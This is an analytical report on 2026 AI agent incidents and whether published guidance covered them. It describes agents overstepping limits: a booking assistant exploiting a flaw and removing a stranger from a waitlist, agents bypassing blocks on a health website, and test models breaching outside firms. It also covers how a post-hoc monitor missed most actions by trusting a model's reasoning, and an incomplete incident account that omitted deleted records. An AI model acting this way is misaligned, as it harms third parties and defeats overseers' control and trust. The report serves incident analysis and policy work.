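An Australian broadcaster reported on 10 August that a man named Andrew had asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. According to Axios, the assistant found a flaw in the gym's booking system and booked him into classes months beyond the normal limit. Andrew then asked it to move him up a waiting list, and it removed another customer.

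When the user asked the assistant to put the other customer back on the gym waitlist, it replied that it could not, according to Information Age. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the software checked whether a user was allowed to book a class or join a queue, but not whether they were allowed to remove somebody else from one. The other customer would have had to rejoin at the back, and nobody appears to have contacted them.

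The other request came from OpenAI. In June, its models were looking up statistics about Australia for an internal evaluation when they ran into blocks on a public health website. They got around the blocks, reached non-public files and wrote files to the server, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the models reached patient records.

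### Which recommendations applied

The incidents involved three kinds of failure: people did not follow a known rule, the rule was too vague to apply, or no rule covered the problem. Several incidents involved more than one kind.

| Case | Missing or failed safeguard | Closest published advice | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Meta and Google tests | A closed network and live monitoring | Isolation, live monitoring and approval for outgoing connections (Five Eyes agencies) | Known rule not carried out |
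| UK institute's test | Tight limits on internet use | The institute's own sandboxing guidelines | Known rule not carried out |
| Claude tests | A statement of what was off limits | Explicit "do-not-do" rules (Five Eyes agencies) | Rule too vague |
| Health website | An instruction to stop when a site refuses access | Stop and consult a human when uncertain (Five Eyes agencies) | Rule too vague |
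| Gym booking | Approval before removing another customer | Approval for high-impact actions (Five Eyes agencies) | Rule too vague |
| UK institute's test | A task that the agent could complete by permitted means | None in the Five Eyes guidance | No rule |
| Gym booking | A remedy for the removed customer | None in the Five Eyes guidance | No rule |

#### Known rules that nobody carried out

In 2023, OpenAI's researchers had recommended limiting what agents can do, monitoring them automatically and keeping a way to interrupt them. The more detailed Five Eyes guidance appeared in May 2026, too late to affect at least two of the Claude cases.

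Anthropic wrongly believed that the network was closed, and nobody checked. It had not rejected the advice on isolation. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs live, could have revealed the error sooner. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so someone who received an alert would probably have had time to intervene.

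The UK's AISI deliberately allowed open internet access in this evaluation, although it used fine-grained network controls in all its others. It had judged open access acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. IMDA's advice to treat a new model as a trigger for review fits this case well.

Live monitoring also has to use the right evidence. When Anthropic replayed the cases through a monitor that reviews records after the event, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. It had treated as true the model's written claim that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

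ASD and its partners recommend looking for discrepancies between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour. That check might have missed Mythos 5, because its actions matched its stated intentions. It was mistaken about where it was, and network records could have shown this.

#### Rules too vague to apply

The sentence "you have no internet access" describes the environment but doesn't prohibit anything, though a tester could easily think it satisfied the advice to give an agent explicit prohibitions. When it turned out to be false, the model had no instruction about what to leave alone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now tells testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead, and to list permitted targets and actions.

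A better prompt would probably help with some models more than others. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 case with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 carried on despite stronger signs that its surroundings were real and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so a better prompt can't replace a closed network.

The gym case shows a problem with the term "low-risk". One day after the news report, ASD linked the case to its May guidance as an example of specification gaming, and told individuals to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Most people would already consider booking a fitness class or looking up health statistics low-risk. In both cases the harm came from the method the agent chose. A rule about what the agent may do to other people's accounts and systems could cover that, but a rule that sorts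 tasks by subject cannot.

ASD's notice also advises people to review and approve an agent's actions, especially when the agent deals with outside services or other users. This advice is more specific than the May guidance and fits the case better. Its effect would still depend on whether the approval request showed Andrew that the agent was going to cancel another customer's place.

#### Problems that no rule covered

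In some of the UK institute's runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise appear impossible to solve within the permitted scope. The institute thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking, although some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed. Anthropic's new testing rules tell testers to confirm that a task is solvable, but the Five Eyes guidance does not.

The guidance also does not explain how to remedy harm to an outsider. It recommends undoing an agent's actions and assigning responsibility for harm, which an organisation can do within its own systems. Andrew was a private user with no power to restore a stranger's place. ASD's notice advises companies that run online services to check users' authority properly and look for flaws, but does not specify who should tell the person who lost their place.

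### Does guidance for deployers reach laboratories?

The guidance from ASD and its partners only partly covers hacking tests. It is written for developers as well as deployers and recommends sandbox tests before an agent goes into production, but it treats testing mainly as a precaution against later danger. A hacking test is itself dangerous, because testers switch off safeguards and tell the agent to attack something. The advice to limit agents to low-risk tasks makes little sense for such tests. Taken literally, it would rule out some of the tests of dangerous abilities that the same document recommends.

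Anthropic's own security work had a similar gap. In April the company began strengthening its defences across the company and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It now says it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by third parties.

On 31 August, Anthropic published rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

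- Close the internet by default and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape from the sandbox, under close supervision, before the real test begins.
- Confirm that the task is solvable.
- State what is in and out of scope.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that leaves its scope.

The US agencies' October guidance is also aimed at such testers, so the gap has narrowed since the summer. Both documents are voluntary for testers in general, although Anthropic can refuse to supply models to a partner that rejects its terms. The EU AI Act excludes testing before release unless it takes place in real-world conditions. The Act doesn't specify how to treat a supposedly closed test that reaches the real world by mistake.

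Some causes arise in training, which deployers cannot influence. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without certain exercises that teach a model to accept legitimate limits. Staff had found that version more usable, and the company had only weak evidence about the exercises. It now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a simulated hacking task, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 and 33 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated tester was provoking bad behaviour.

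Laboratory cases also differ from ordinary use in ways that should somewhat reassure deployers, although the gym case happened in ordinary use. Anthropic says the filters on its released models would have blocked the three main attacks. A separate safeguard in Claude Code would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's.

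### The limits of case reports

Most of these accounts come from the organisations whose agents caused the incidents, and later evidence has changed one of the accounts. In July, Anthropic described its first three cases as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. In September, it said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and found "biased reasoning" and recklessness. The July report also said that Opus 4.7 had accessed several hundred rows of a company's data, but did not mention that the model had deleted records.

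Meta has said much less. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's first statement brief and vague. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, the company promised a full retrospective.

Developers found many of these cases only because they went looking. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI's disclosure, and the two affected organisations it first reached had not noticed the intrusions. Its search of about 141,000 records missed the fourth case. A later search of 481 million records, which included many other kinds of test and training run, found no further cases of similar severity. A developer that never searches may have nothing to disclose, and would therefore look safer than one that searches.

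The cases are also not independent, because Irregular was involved in the tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google. The three companies' disclosures are therefore weaker evidence of a widespread pattern than they first appear. The OECD's incident monitor has two entries on the Meta case, both with AI-generated summaries, so anyone counting entries would count that incident twice. The entries also differ on harm. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classifies the event as harm to property.

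The UK institute's report is unusual in giving the total number of runs. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21 per cent, and accounted for all but one of the 10 runs with such actions. This figure does not measure how often agents in use take unsanctioned actions, because the test runs had open internet access and no filters, and some had faulty prompts. The runs were also not fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

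Outside investigation could make the accounts more reliable. Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, an initial eight weeks to investigate all four cases, with access to records and staff. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on wider access in October. Negative results would also help, though they rarely make the news. For example, METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

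### Who has to report an incident

The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* noted that the cases raised questions about disclosure standards. The main documents set very different expectations for disclosure.

| Document | What it expects | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance | Plan and rehearse a response, and share intelligence with trusted partners | No |
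| US key practices, October 2026 | Prepare for and respond to incidents that an agent causes | No |
| IMDA's framework | Users report problems to their organisation | No |
| China's Implementation Opinions | Reporting for everyday uses, with recalls possible in sensitive sectors | Policy that awaits detailed rules |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems, and developers of models with systemic risk, report serious incidents to the authorities | Yes, but the high-risk duties do not apply yet |
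| GDPR | Organisations report risky breaches of personal data within 72 hours of learning of them | Yes |

The Five Eyes advice on response plans is also too narrow for these cases. Its most specific recommendation is to detect, contain and recover from "agent compromise", which suggests an attacker. No attacker had taken over any of these agents, and the organisations that needed help were not the ones running them.

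Without a common deadline, developers have decided for themselves how quickly to report incidents. Anthropic identified its first three cases on 24 July and sent notices to the affected organisations three days later, but had not reached one of them by 30 July. OpenAI discovered the Australian intrusion in August and told the government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. It said it had been checking the facts. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long".

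A reporting deadline that starts when somebody learns of an incident does not speed up detection. The fourth Claude case happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. The GDPR's 72-hour deadline would not have helped the organisations that had not noticed an intrusion, because it would have started only when Anthropic told them. Requiring developers to search their test records regularly would address that delay more directly.

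None of these rules would do much for the customer whom Andrew's assistant removed from a fitness class. Losing a place in a class is not a serious incident under the EU AI Act, and the customer appeared to the assistant only as a string of letters and numbers. The booking company was probably the only party that could have identified the customer and restored their place.
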